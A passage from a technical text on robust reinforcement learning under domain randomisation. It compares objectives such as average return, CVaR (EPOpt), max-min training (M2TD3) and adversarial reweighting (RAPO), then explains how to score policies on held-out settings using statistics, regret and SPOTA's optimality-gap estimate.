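2. Run the current policy for one episode at each setting, recording states, actions and rewards.
3. Estimate whether the rewards that followed each action were better or worse than expected.
4. Adjust the policy's weights so that the better actions become more likely and the worse ones less likely.
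5. Discard the batch and start again.

In *EPOpt*, Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016) drew 240 settings per round for a simulated one-legged hopper and ran one episode of up to 1,000 steps in each. Over 200 rounds, this came to at most 48 million simulated steps.

Steps 3 and 4 usually follow the policy gradient. For $N$ episodes it is approximately

$$\nabla_\theta J\approx\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}\sum_t\big(R_{k,t}-b(s_{k,t})\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_{k,t}\mid s_{k,t}),$$

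where $R_{k,t}$ is the sum of rewards in episode $k$ from step $t$ onwards, $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the policy chooses action $a$ in state $s$, and $b$ is a *baseline*, a prediction of the return from that state.

Randomisation makes this comparison noisier. If the baseline does not depend on the setting, a sensible action on a wet floor can look bad because the floor is wet. Such errors cancel over many episodes, but they slow learning. Only the training program uses the prediction network, so the network can receive the true setting even when the policy never will. Several methods below do this.

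Some algorithms skip step 5 and store old episodes for reuse, which saves simulation.

### A fixed set or fresh draws

The loop above draws new settings in every round. The alternative is to draw a set once and train on it throughout. Nguyen-Le and Matni (2026), in *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis*, compared the two in a problem simple enough for proofs, the linear-quadratic regulator. The state evolves as

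$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+w_t,$$

where $u_t$ is the action and $w_t$ is random noise. The policy is a single matrix $K$, with $u_t=-Kx_t$, and the cost is the long-run average of a quadratic penalty on states and actions. A setting is a pair of matrices $(A,B)$. The aim is to find the $K$ with the lowest cost averaged over settings, and each update uses the average gradient from $M$ freshly drawn systems.

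The average cost is not a convex function of $K$, so gradient descent could in principle stop at a controller that isn't optimal. The proof shows that, near the optimum, the excess cost is at most four times the squared size of the gradient, so any point there with zero gradient has the lowest possible average cost. The main theorem assumes that training starts from a controller in this region that stabilises every system. With small enough steps, enough updates and large enough batches, the final controller's average cost is, with high probability, within a chosen error $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible. The number of updates grows only with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, but the batch size grows roughly with $1/\varepsilon^2$, so halving the error takes about four times as many systems per update.

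The theorem applies only when the systems are nearly identical. Under its assumptions, a system with four state variables, such as a pole on a cart, has a cost of at least 4, so the permitted spread of the matrices is at most $1/(50{,}000\times4^6)$, or about five billionths. Nguyen-Le and Matni call these conditions very restrictive.

In one experiment, controllers were trained to balance a pole whose length was drawn uniformly between 0.2 and 0.8 metres. Each of the 1,000 runs had 10,000 updates, with eight systems per update. Drawing eight new systems for each update gave controllers with lower average cost and less variation between runs than using a fixed set of eight. It also took 22% longer, at 40.5 seconds per run instead of 33.1.

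The fresh version trained on 80,000 pole lengths and the fixed version on only eight. In a random set of eight, the shortest pole would average about 0.27 metres. The result is good evidence against very small fixed sets, but it does not show how a fixed set of several hundred would compare. Fresh draws are the sensible default unless preparing each new setting takes a lot of work.

### What the policy can know

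If a tenth of the docking robot's floors are wet, the best of the earlier memoryless policies brakes early on every floor and has an average return of −65. A policy that receives the true friction as an input brakes late on dry floors, for a return of −60, and early on wet ones, for a return of −65, so it averages −60.5. A policy with memory can come close to this average because a brief test of the brakes adds less than one step.

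*Robust Policy Learning over Multiple Uncertainty Sets* (Xie, Sodhani and colleagues, 2022) introduces SIRSA, a method that trains several networks to predict the environment's parameters from the most recent states, actions and rewards. The policy receives the mean of these predictions as an estimate and their spread as a measure of its uncertainty. It is trained to do well in the hardest share of the settings that remain plausible, so it specialises to a setting only when the parameters are clear and is otherwise cautious.

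The table compares SIRSA with three other policies on a simulated half-cheetah and on a robot arm that inserts pegs. EPOpt trains on the worst episodes and reacts only to the current state. A second version also receives a rough range that contains the true setting. For each of 20 new ranges, Xie and colleagues drew 50 settings and recorded the lowest and average returns. The ± figures are standard errors over ten trained policies.

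| Information beyond the current state | Half-cheetah, lowest | Half-cheetah, average | Peg insertion, lowest | Peg insertion, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (EPOpt) | 2,272 ± 218 | 2,717 ± 324 | 43 ± 5 | 75 ± 8 |
| Rough range (EPOpt) | 3,806 ± 224 | 4,477 ± 231 | 71 ± 4 | 97 ± 3 |
| Rough range and recent history (SIRSA) | 4,146 ± 112 | 4,872 ± 74 | 83 ± 5 | 110 ± 3 |
| True parameters | 4,246 ± 59 | 4,851 ± 38 | 78 ± 4 | 122 ± 2 |

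Information from the rough range helped both the average and the tail, but it does not explain the whole difference. In another half-cheetah test, the rough range was the full training range, so it carried no information. Plain EPOpt achieved a return of 1,516 ± 253, while the version that received the range achieved 3,360 ± 498, so training on many smaller ranges must itself have helped. SIRSA achieved 4,281 ± 73.

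On a four-legged robot, the policy that received the true parameters did no better than EPOpt. Their lowest returns were 172 ± 4 and 172 ± 7, which suggests that nearly the same gait worked in every setting.

Inference also fails when the evidence comes too late. In the peg task, a nearby box accepts only small pegs and a more distant one accepts all sizes, and the arm has to choose a box before it can learn the size of the peg. In a simpler navigation task, a policy that inferred the parameters and was trained for average return did better than range-based EPOpt when it didn't know its own speed, which one step reveals, but worse when it didn't know the size of an obstacle, which it could discover only by hitting the obstacle.

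A policy that receives measured parameters can fail when the measurement is wrong. If a sensor reads a wet floor as dry, the specialised docking policy brakes late and crashes, whereas the compromise policy would have stopped. Using recent experience as well gives some protection. When Xie and colleagues gave policies parameter ranges that excluded the true setting, the policies that also used recent experience deteriorated more slowly.

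SIRSA needs the true parameters during training, which a simulator can supply, and requires training extra prediction networks. A recurrent network can learn to use history without explicit predictions, though it can be harder to train.

### Training on the worst episodes

Better information cannot remove every bad case, so some methods change the objective. EPOpt, the early standard, maximises the average return over the worst fraction $\varepsilon$ of cases. This average is known as the conditional value at risk (CVaR). After each batch of episodes, EPOpt finds the return below which a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the episodes fall, discards every episode above it, and updates the policy on the rest.

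The rule follows from another way to write CVaR. If $R(\tau)$ is the return of an episode $\tau$, then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(\theta)=\max_y\Big\{y-\frac1\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,y-R(\tau))\big]\Big\},$$

and the maximum occurs where $y$ is the threshold just described. At a maximum, a small change in $y$ has no first-order effect, so the gradient can treat $y$ as fixed:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon=\frac1\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbf{1}\{R(\tau)\le y\}\,\big(R(\tau)-y\big)\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

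The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 for episodes at or below the threshold and 0 for the others, so good episodes drop out.

Early training can fail because the factor $R(\tau)-y$ in the formula is never positive, so the update can only discourage bad episodes and never directly reinforces the best ones. Rajeswaran and colleagues found that learning was unstable when they used a small $\varepsilon$ from the start, so they trained on all episodes for the first 100 rounds. They also replaced $y$ with a baseline fitted to the bad episodes, because performance fell quickly without it.

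For the docking robot, suppose one floor in fifty is wet and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. The worst tenth of late-braking episodes then contains the 2% of all episodes that crash, with a return of −160, and another 8% that stop normally, with a return of −60. Their average is −80. Cautious braking has a return of −65, so it is better by this measure, although it is worse on the ordinary average. With this $\varepsilon$, cautious braking is better once more than one floor in 200 is wet, compared with one in 20 under average-return training.

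In their 2016 hopper experiment, Rajeswaran and colleagues varied torso mass, ground friction, joint damping and joint inertia. They trained policies with different values of $\varepsilon$ and tested them on a grid of settings. Setting $\varepsilon$ to 1 keeps every episode and gives ordinary domain randomisation.

| Training | Average return | 5th percentile | 10th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
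| Nominal setting only | 1,710 | 352 | 414 | 1,323 |
| All episodes ($\varepsilon=1$) | 3,224 | 1,198 | 1,354 | 3,461 |
| Worst half ($\varepsilon=0.5$) | 3,122 | 984 | 1,196 | 3,430 |
| Worst fifth ($\varepsilon=0.2$) | 3,097 | 1,527 | 1,833 | 3,362 |
| Worst tenth ($\varepsilon=0.1$) | 3,063 | 1,618 | 2,848 | 3,286 |
| Worst twentieth ($\varepsilon=0.05$) | 2,889 | 1,662 | 2,633 | 2,939 |

Most of the improvement in the average came from randomisation. Training on only the worst tenth of episodes, instead of all of them, then lowered the average return by 5% and more than doubled the 10th percentile, but raised the 5th percentile much less. With the worst 5% ($\varepsilon=0.05$), the policy begins to be over-cautious: the median falls by another 11% and the 5th percentile barely rises. Training on the worst half gave lower returns in the tail than training on all episodes, so differences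 of a couple of hundred points may be noise.

EPOpt discards most of the episodes it simulates. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, the program runs 240 episodes and trains on only 24. EPOpt also selects episodes rather than settings, so an unlucky start at an easy setting can take the place of a typical episode at a hard one. It can also fail to learn, as it often did in Packer and colleagues' comparison. Poor performance even at the nominal setting is a sign of this failure.

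### Training against the worst setting

Max-min training goes further and maximises the return at the single worst setting:

$$\max_\theta\min_{\xi}J(\theta,\xi).$$

The difficulty is finding that setting, which changes whenever the policy does. M2TD3, from Tanabe, Sato and colleagues (2022), in *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method*, trains a value network $Q(s,a,\xi)$ that predicts the return for any state, action and setting. The policy sees only the state. The program keeps five candidates for the worst setting and repeats the following:

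1. Use the value network to estimate the policy's return at each candidate.
2. Adjust the policy to raise the lowest estimate.
3. At the same time, move that candidate in the direction that lowers it.
4. Replace any candidate that lies too close to another or is hardly ever the worst.

Training episodes initially use settings from the whole range and later concentrate around the candidates.

It is important to update the policy and the opponent simultaneously, in small steps. An earlier approach, robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), trains the policy against a fixed opponent, then the opponent against a fixed policy. Tanabe and colleagues use the function $y^2-x^2+\alpha xy$ to show how this alternation can diverge. The best $x$ for a given $y$ is $\alpha y/2$, and the best reply $y$ is $-\alpha x/2$. Each full round multiplies the size of the values by $\alpha^2/4$, so they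 grow without limit when $\alpha$ is above 2.

In a comparison on 19 simulated tasks, M2TD3 had a higher worst-case return than domain randomisation on 13 tasks, and domain randomisation had the higher average return on 13. Both methods used the same underlying algorithm and number of training steps, with ten runs each. The table shows some of the variation between tasks.

| Task and number of varied parameters | Worst case, randomisation | Worst case, M2TD3 | Average, randomisation | Average, M2TD3 |
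|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, 2 | 1,640 | 4,130 | 6,320 | 5,440 |
| Inverted pendulum, 1 | 318 | 822 | 932 | 966 |
| Walker, 2 | 2,310 | 3,140 | 4,540 | 4,720 |
| Half-cheetah, 1 | 3,190 | 3,140 | 5,930 | 3,890 |
| Half-cheetah, 1, narrow range | 6,760 | 5,270 | 8,110 | 6,000 |

On the ant, M2TD3 lowered the average return by 14% but raised the worst-case return to two and a half times its previous level. On the half-cheetah, it lowered the average return by a third without improving the worst case.

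On the narrow range, M2TD3 had a lower worst-case return than another policy. Caution alone cannot explain this, because a policy that maximised the worst-case return would do at least as well as any other on that measure. M2TD3's optimisation must therefore have fallen short of the maximum. Tanabe and colleagues suggest that when returns vary little over the range, maximising the average also raises the worst case and is easier.

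M2TD3 needs no extra episodes, but its value network has to be accurate over the whole range of settings, because an error can make the method miss the true worst one. On the inverted pendulum, the worst-case return was 577 with one candidate for the worst setting, 822 with five and 907 with ten, though the standard errors were about 100.

Some worst-case methods are more cautious because they let the environment change at every step. Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson (2024), in *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems*, distinguish this *dynamic* model from the *static* one, in which the setting stays fixed through an episode. Much of the theory also assumes that the worst outcome can be chosen separately for each state and action. Under this assumption, the docking robot could be heavy when it brakes and weak when it accelerates, although no single robot behaves that way. Their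 method, IWOCS, instead finds the fixed setting where the current policy does worst, solves that setting with ordinary reinforcement learning, adds it to a list, and repeats. The combined policy picks the action whose lowest predicted return across the list is highest. Each addition to the list requires a full training run.

### Reweighting adverse dynamics

Between the average and the single worst setting lies a compromise: let an imaginary opponent make bad settings more common, but limit how far it can depart from the original distribution. Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, do this with a method they call RAPO. It works with $K$ simulated settings whose original probabilities are $\rho_k$. Each gets a score $h_k$, which is low if the policy is vulnerable there. The opponent chooses new weights $w_k$ that solve

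$$\min_w\sum_k w_kh_k\quad\text{subject to}\quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(w\,\|\,\rho)\le\kappa.$$

Adding a multiplier $\lambda$ for the limit and setting the derivative to zero gives $h_k+\lambda\log(w_k/\rho_k)=\text{constant}$, and therefore

$$w_k\;\propto\;\rho_k\,e^{-\beta h_k},\qquad\beta=1/\lambda.$$

The program searches for the $\beta$ that uses the full allowance $\kappa$. At $\beta=0$, the weights equal the original probabilities. As $\beta$ grows, they concentrate on the worst setting.

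In the docking robot example, 2% of floors are wet, and late braking returns −60 on dry floors and −160 on wet ones. Using these returns as the scores, with $\beta=0.02$, raises the weight on wet floors from 2% to 13%, which is enough to make early braking the better policy. Once the robot brakes early everywhere, both floors score −65, so the weight on wet floors returns to 2% and late braking is better again. Training could alternate between the two policies. Kim and Sreenath smooth the scores over time and can also restrict sudden changes in the weights.

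To compute the scores, the program takes a sample of recent states and actions, simulates one step from each at every setting, and averages the predicted values of the resulting states. This takes much less computation than running full episodes, but it may underrate a parameter whose harm builds up slowly, because little of that harm appears after one step.

RAPO's second part works within episodes. When the program calculates the value of an action, it samples $m$ possible next states from the weighted settings and replaces their average value with a soft minimum,

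$$-\frac1\eta\log\Big(\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}e^{-\eta V(s_i')}\Big)-\frac{\epsilon}{\eta}.$$

For small $\eta$, the first term is roughly the mean minus $\eta/2$ times the variance, so actions with unpredictable consequences lose value. The constant $\epsilon$ limits the opponent's power at each step, and a small network predicts a suitable $\eta$ for each state and action.

Kim and Sreenath tested policies on a two-legged walker by scaling its mass, inertia, friction or motor torque from 0.5 to 1.5 times the nominal value. RAPO's returns were close to those of an ordinary PPO policy within the training range of 0.8 to 1.2, and it outperformed PPO, domain randomisation, RARL and EPOpt outside that range. Removing either of RAPO's two parts lowered returns outside the training range, and removing both lowered them most.

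They also simulated a quadcopter carrying a load on a cable. Training used loads up to 0.25 kg and cables up to 0.5 m long. The extrapolation test used a 0.5 kg load, a 1 m cable and disturbances up to twice as strong as those in training.

| Method | Crashes in extrapolation test | Tracking error in extrapolation test (cm) | Tracking error in training range (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 40% | 18.2 | 7.5 |
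| PPO with domain randomisation | 12% | 14.6 | 7.8 |
| EPOpt | 16% | 13.9 | 9.1 |
| RARL | 25% | 15.2 | 8.4 |
| RAPO | 0% | 9.4 | 7.6 |

EPOpt has the largest tracking error under ordinary conditions, a usual drawback of cautious training, while RAPO loses almost no accuracy there. RAPO's crash result is weaker evidence than it looks, because zero crashes in 20 episodes, the stated sample, is compatible with a true rate of up to 14%. The reported rates of 12% and 16% cannot come from 20 episodes. The tracking errors also exclude episodes that ended in a crash, which favours the methods that crashed most.

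Each update takes more computation than in PPO because the program has to simulate steps at all $K$ settings from the same states. This requires a simulator that can restart from an arbitrary state. Performance improved as the number of settings increased to about 16 and changed little at 32. Every run in that comparison finished within 45 minutes.

### Sampling informative settings

*Active Domain Randomization* (Mehta, Diaz and colleagues, 2019) keeps the parameter ranges fixed and learns where to sample within them. A group of sampling policies proposes settings, and the method runs the control policy at each proposed setting and at the nominal one. A network called a *discriminator* is trained to tell the two kinds of episode apart. The sampling policies earn more reward for settings whose episodes the discriminator easily identifies, and an extra term keeps the group spread out. The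 control policy trains only on the proposed settings. As it learns to behave at one of them as it does at the nominal setting, the reward for proposing that setting falls and sampling moves elsewhere.

Mehta and colleagues' first example was a simulated lunar lander, which was harder to land when its engine was weak. Engine strength varied from 8 to 20, with a nominal value of 13. Uniform sampling produced policies that failed at low strengths, while active sampling produced one that performed almost as well as a policy trained only on a hand-picked range of 8 to 11. The policy trained on that range also landed well with stronger engines, so training on hard settings carried over to easy ones. This need not happen in other tasks. For example, a docking policy trained only on wet floors would be five steps slow on every dry floor.

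In a puck-pushing task, policies trained with friction and damping between 0.67 and 1.0 times the nominal values were tested on lower values, where the puck slides further. Active sampling beat uniform sampling in all but one of the test regions. The policy trained with uniform sampling at first improved on the hard settings but later got worse, apparently because it forgot what it had learned. On two real robot tasks, with five policies per method and 25 goals per policy in each condition, active sampling gave similar or better results with less variation.

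The method does not explicitly optimise average or worst-case performance. It also rewards difference from the nominal setting rather than difficulty, so it can spend time on settings that look unusual but are not difficult for the policy. Each proposed episode needs a matching nominal episode that is not used to train the policy, which roughly doubles the amount of simulation.

The main danger is including settings that no policy can solve. When Mehta and colleagues let engine strength go as low as 6, sampling concentrated below about 8, where the lander almost always hit the ground too fast, and the resulting policies were useless. A plot of the sampled settings made the cause obvious, and narrowing the range fixed the problem. Designers can use the same kind of plot to check a range before they test on hardware.

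### The case for each objective

The objectives in this section differ in how much error they allow for in the uncertainty distribution $p$. Average-return training uses $p$ as given. CVaR at level $\varepsilon$ equals the lowest average return under any reweighting that makes no setting more than $1/\varepsilon$ times as likely as $p$ does. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, wet floors that make up 2% of $p$ can count for up to 20%, which again gives late braking a CVaR of −80. RAPO limits the total divergence of the reweighted distribution from $p$, and max-min training places no limit on the reweighting.

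Average-return training is right when the probabilities of the settings are reliable and the rewards reflect real consequences. A company with a thousand docking robots may prefer to save five steps on every dry floor and accept an occasional crash, if −100 accurately reflects the harm a crash does. This objective also learns from every episode and tends to train reliably. On narrow parameter ranges, it can even achieve the best worst-case return.

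Protecting against bad settings makes more sense when their probabilities are guesses, as they usually are for conditions nobody has measured. For the docking robot, if 10% of floors are wet instead of 2%, the other policy has the higher average return. The average also hides losses that fall on particular robots, since one that works on a permanently wet floor crashes every time, however well the others do. If a crash could injure someone, a penalty of 100 steps is not a credible estimate of the harm, and a designer who has no better figure may prefer to set a minimum acceptable return.

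Max-min training depends heavily on the edges of the range, which designers often consider least. If the edges include an unsolvable setting, the objective does not favour a policy that stops safely in every other setting. CVaR over the worst tenth of settings reduces this problem, but unsolvable settings still fill up that tenth. Designers should therefore remove unsolvable settings before using either method.

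### Choosing a method

A reasonable order is to begin with the cheapest method and add protection only where the validation returns call for it.

1. Train with fresh draws for average return, and keep this policy as the standard of comparison.
2. Examine its returns setting by setting. Where it fails, train a specialist. If the specialist fails too, even with longer training, reconsider the range.
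3. If different settings need different behaviour and the parameters show themselves in time, add memory or explicit inference. This can raise both the average and the tail, whereas a more cautious objective usually trades one for the other.
4. If the tail is still too low, try EPOpt with $\varepsilon$ between 0.1 and 0.2, after a period of training on all episodes. It takes only a few extra lines of code.
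5. If hard but solvable settings are too rare for the policy to practise, try active sampling and watch where the samples go.
6. If the task has a firm minimum return and only a few uncertain parameters, try M2TD3. RAPO is worth testing when the policy may have to work beyond its training range and the simulator can restart from any state.
7. Compare each result with the first policy on the same validation settings. A higher tail and a lower average are the price of caution, and the designer can decide whether to pay it. If both are lower, training has probably failed, and the designer should try a longer warm-up, a larger $\varepsilon$ or new random seeds before blaming the objective.

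## Scoring a policy on held-out settings

A held-out test produces thousands of episode returns, which the designer must reduce to a few numbers. The choice of numbers can determine which policy looks best. The strength of the evidence depends mainly on how many settings the designer tested and how they chose them.

### From episodes to a score

1. Freeze the policy. This means fixing its weights, switching off any random exploration that served only for training, and fixing any running averages that rescale its inputs. A policy with memory can still use it within an episode.
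2. Run several episodes at every held-out setting. Give all the policies in a comparison the same starting states and sensor noise.
3. Average the returns within each setting.
4. Summarise these averages across settings. This gives the policy's score.
5. To judge a training method, repeat steps 1 to 4 for policies trained with different random seeds, and report the average and spread of their scores.

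Zouitine and colleagues run five episodes at each setting and train with ten seeds. The sample code in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also defaults to five episodes per scenario.

Step 4 has to come before averaging over seeds. Suppose the policy trained with one seed returns 400 on dry floors and 0 on wet ones, and the policy trained with another seed does the reverse. Averaging their returns first gives 200 on each floor and so a worst case of 200, although each policy's own worst case is 0.

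A policy's score also depends on the episode step limit and on whether the return is discounted. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, tested one algorithm on a task where a weak car has to rock its way up a hill. The algorithm's results looked much better and less variable with a limit of 200 steps per episode than with a limit of 10,000, because the short limit caps how much return the agent can lose by getting stuck. They also recommend scoring the undiscounted return when discounting is used only to help training.

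Write $R_i$ for a policy's average return at setting $i$ of $N$ held-out settings. The usual scores are:

- *Mean return*, $\frac1N\sum_i R_i$.
- *Worst-case return*, $\min_i R_i$. This covers only the settings in the test, and an untested one may be worse.
- *CVaR* at fraction $\varepsilon$, the average of the lowest $\varepsilon N$ values of $R_i$. With $\varepsilon=1$ it equals the mean, and with $\varepsilon=1/N$ it equals the worst case. Some texts define CVaR for losses, so the worst values are then the highest.
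- *Success rate*, the share of episodes that reach a stated goal, or the share of settings at which the policy meets a stated standard.
- *Generalisation gap*, the mean return on training settings minus the mean return on held-out ones.

An overall success rate can hide how failures are spread across settings. One policy might succeed in 90% of episodes at every setting, while another succeeds in every episode at 90% of settings and fails in every episode at the rest. Both succeed in 90% of episodes overall, but if each setting represents a different robot, the second policy never works on a tenth of the robots.

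If the settings are cluster representatives, these averages need the cluster weights.

### Two policies and several rankings

Suppose two policies have these average returns on the same ten settings, which are independent draws from the uncertainty distribution:

| Setting | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 500 | 500 | 490 | 490 | 480 | 480 | 470 | 470 | 460 | 60 |
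| Policy B | 440 | 435 | 430 | 425 | 420 | 420 | 415 | 410 | 405 | 400 |

The ranking depends on the score:

| Score | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 440 | 420 |
| Median | 480 | 420 |
| CVaR, worst fifth | 260 | 402.5 |
| Worst case | 60 | 400 |
| Settings with a return of at least 450 | 9 | 0 |
| Settings with a return of at least 400 | 9 | 10 |

A's two lowest returns, which make up its worst fifth, are 460 and 60, with an average of 260. B's are 405 and 400, with an average of 402.5. B has the higher CVaR at every fraction up to the worst six tenths, and A has the higher CVaR from seven tenths upwards. Which policy has the higher success rate depends on the threshold, which is one reason to fix the threshold in advance.

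Another option is the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of the scores before averaging. It gives A 480 and B 420, which hides A's failure. Patterson and colleagues think it is most useful across collections of tasks, where some are trivial and others nearly impossible, but they warn against using it to hide failures. DQN, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm, had rare catastrophic failures in nearly every environment they tried, and the interquartile mean would discard them.

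Real benchmarks also produce conflicting rankings. Zouitine and colleagues tested RARL alongside domain randomisation and M2TD3, and rescaled the results so that a policy trained at the nominal setting scores 0 and M2TD3 scores 1. Averaged over five tasks, RARL did worse than the nominal policy on mean return (−0.30) but better in the worst case (0.33). This rescaling is unreliable when the two reference policies perform similarly. On a task where a humanoid has to stand up, for example, M2TD3's worst-case score was 1.0 with a spread of 3.32.

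### Episodes, settings and training seeds

Policy A's 20-point lead over policy B in mean return could easily be luck. A leads by 55 to 65 points at nine of the ten settings and trails by 340 at the tenth, so the standard error of the mean difference is 40 points. If settings like the tenth make up 10% of the distribution, a new sample of ten would include none of them 35% of the time, and A would then lead by about 60 points. The sample would include two or more of them 26% of the time, and B would then lead.

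Running more episodes at the same ten settings would not help. Suppose a policy's true return varies between settings with standard deviation $\sigma_S$, and its return varies between episodes at one setting with standard deviation $\sigma_E$. With $N$ independently drawn settings and $m$ episodes at each, the variance of the estimated mean return is

$$\frac{\sigma_S^2}{N}+\frac{\sigma_E^2}{Nm}.$$

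More episodes reduce only the second term. If both standard deviations are 100 and the designer can afford 1,000 episodes, the standard error depends heavily on how they divide them:

| Settings | Episodes at each | Standard error of the mean return |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 31.8 |
| 100 | 10 | 10.5 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 4.5 |

With ten settings, even an unlimited number of episodes would leave a standard error of 31.6.

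One episode at each of many settings is best for estimating the mean. The worst case and CVaR need more episodes per setting, because the lowest of many noisy averages is usually below the true worst-case return. Suppose a policy has a true return of 400 at all 100 settings, and single episodes vary around it with a standard deviation of 50. With one episode per setting, the lowest result will be about 275. With 25 per setting, the lowest average will be about 375.

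*No Regrets* (2024) reduces this bias by running the policy again on the settings where it did worst and reporting only the new results. Some of those settings may have scored badly in the first run only by chance, so the new average can be slightly higher than the true CVaR. This error also shrinks with more episodes in the first run.

Training seeds matter when the designer is judging a training method rather than one finished policy. In one of Patterson and colleagues' examples, DQN produced a very poor policy in about 5% of training runs. Ten runs have a 60% chance of including no such failure, which would make the method look better and more consistent than it is. About 30 runs were enough to estimate average performance accurately.

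Patterson and colleagues also distinguish confidence intervals from tolerance intervals. A confidence interval for the mean narrows as runs accumulate, but a tolerance interval covers the scores of a stated share of the policies the method produces, say 90%, and stays wide if those scores differ. A designer who plans to train once and use the resulting policy should look at the tolerance interval.

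Ten policies tested for five episodes at each of 100 settings give 5,000 returns, but these come from only ten training runs and 100 settings. Dividing their standard deviation by $\sqrt{5000}$ would greatly understate the error. Training more policies would not reduce the error that comes from having only 100 settings.

Estimating success rates precisely also takes many trials. In *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark for robot policies, the 95% interval for a single task is about ±30 percentage points with ten episodes and ±10 with 100, when the true success rate is near 50%. According to *Physical AI*, a test at the 5% significance level needs about 356 independent trials per policy to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one.

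Testing both policies on the same settings can reduce this number. *Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* (2026) counts the scenarios where only the new policy succeeds and those where only the reference policy does. Scenarios where both succeed or both fail don't affect the difference, so a setting that is hard for both policies adds no noise to the comparison.

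### Easy and hard settings

A return of 60 may be a failure or the best that any policy can do at that setting. B earns 400 at the tenth setting, so A's 60 is a failure. When no other policy does well, the designer can train a specialist at that setting and calculate the *regret*, which is the specialist's return minus the policy's return.

The docking robot shows the difference:

| Floor friction | Late braking | Cautious braking | Specialist |
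|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −60 | −65 | −60 |
| 0.2 | −160 | −65 | −65 |
| 0.03 | −160 | −160 | −160 |

Both policies have the same worst-case return, about −160, but the largest regret is 95 for late braking and 5 for cautious braking. Only late braking crashes on a floor where stopping is possible.

Differences in difficulty can also distort the generalisation gap. Suppose specialists average 500 on the training settings and 400 on the held-out ones, and a policy averages 480 and 380. Its generalisation gap is 100, but its regret is 20 on both sets. The policy generalises well, and the gap arises because the held-out settings are harder.

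*Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* (2026) avoids the need for specialists by generating environments whose lowest possible cost is already known. It divides each policy's cost by that optimum, so a ratio of 1.2 means a cost 20% above the optimum, whatever the scale of the task. The ratio becomes unstable when the optimal cost is near zero, and it makes little sense for returns that can be positive or negative.

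For an ordinary simulator, specialists only approximate the optimum, so an undertrained specialist makes regret look too small, or even negative. One general policy may also be unable to match the specialists. For example, without memory or a friction sensor, the docking robot must have some regret on either dry or wet floors.

### SPOTA and the optimality gap

A fairer standard for a single general policy is the best possible general policy. SPOTA (Simulation-based Policy Optimization with Transferability Assessment) estimates how far a policy falls short of that standard. *Domain Randomization for Simulation-Based Policy Optimization with Transferability Assessment* (Muratore, Treede and colleagues, 2018) proposed the method. *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (Muratore, Gienger and Peters, 2019) refined it and tested it on real machines.

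If $J(\theta)$ is the average return of a policy with weights $\theta$ over the uncertainty distribution, its *optimality gap* is

$$G(\theta)=\max_{\theta'}J(\theta')-J(\theta).$$

Nobody can calculate this directly, so SPOTA replaces $J$ with the average $\hat J_n$ over $n$ new settings:

$$\hat G_n(\theta)=\max_{\theta'}\hat J_n(\theta')-\hat J_n(\theta).$$

On average, this estimate is too high by exactly the simulation optimisation bias, the same bias that inflates training returns.

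The 2018 paper states that the estimate can never be too low. The 2019 paper corrects this, stating that the estimate is at least as high as the true gap on average but can be lower in a single sample. In a toy problem where someone has to set a catapult without knowing whether they are on Mars or Venus, the estimate from 30 settings was 4.97 metres, and the true gap was 4.23 metres.

The full procedure is:

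1. Draw a set of settings and train a candidate policy on them.
2. Draw new settings. Starting from the candidate's weights, train a reference policy on them. Repeat this to get several reference policies, each with its own settings.
3. Run the candidate and each reference policy on that reference policy's settings, with the same starting states and sensor noise. Record how much better the reference policy does at each setting.
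4. If the candidate does better than the reference policy at some setting, try the other reference policies there. If none of them beats the candidate, record a difference of zero.
5. Calculate an upper confidence limit for the average difference.
6. If the limit is no higher than a chosen threshold $\beta$, stop and keep the candidate. Otherwise increase the number of settings, for example by doubling it, and repeat.

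Step 5 uses the bootstrap. The program draws many samples, with replacement, from the recorded differences and calculates the mean of each. If $\bar G$ is the original mean and $Q_{0.05}$ is the 5th percentile of the resampled means, the 95% upper limit is $2\bar G-Q_{0.05}$. For example, a mean of 40 and a 5th percentile of 33 give a limit of 47.

This limit is approximate, and several things can make it too low. Ordinary reinforcement learning may not find the best policy for the new settings, particularly when it starts from the candidate's weights and the best policy behaves very differently from the candidate. Muratore and colleagues regard this dependence on the optimiser as the method's main limitation. The bootstrap also treats the differences recorded with one reference policy as independent, although they are correlated. The program checks the limit after every round and stops the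 first time a candidate passes. If an inadequate candidate had a 5% chance of passing each time, ten independent rounds would give about a 40% chance of accepting one.

A small optimality gap does not rule out failures either. If a tenth of floors are wet, late braking averages only five points less than cautious braking. With a threshold of 10 points, SPOTA could accept the late-braking policy even though it crashes on every wet floor.

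The method also requires a lot of training. With ten reference policies, each trained on as many settings as the candidate, only one eleventh of the training goes into the policy that the designer keeps. Muratore and colleagues argue that putting all of the training into one policy would probably make it more robust, but would leave no way to estimate the gap.

In their simulations of a plate that balances a ball, the upper limit generally fell as the number of settings grew, though not in every run. On the real plate, PPO policies trained only at the nominal setting failed in all but 2 trials, while randomised policies mostly succeeded. The randomised policies included some from EPOpt, which has no such stopping rule, so the trials are stronger evidence for randomisation than for the rule.

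### What zero failures can show

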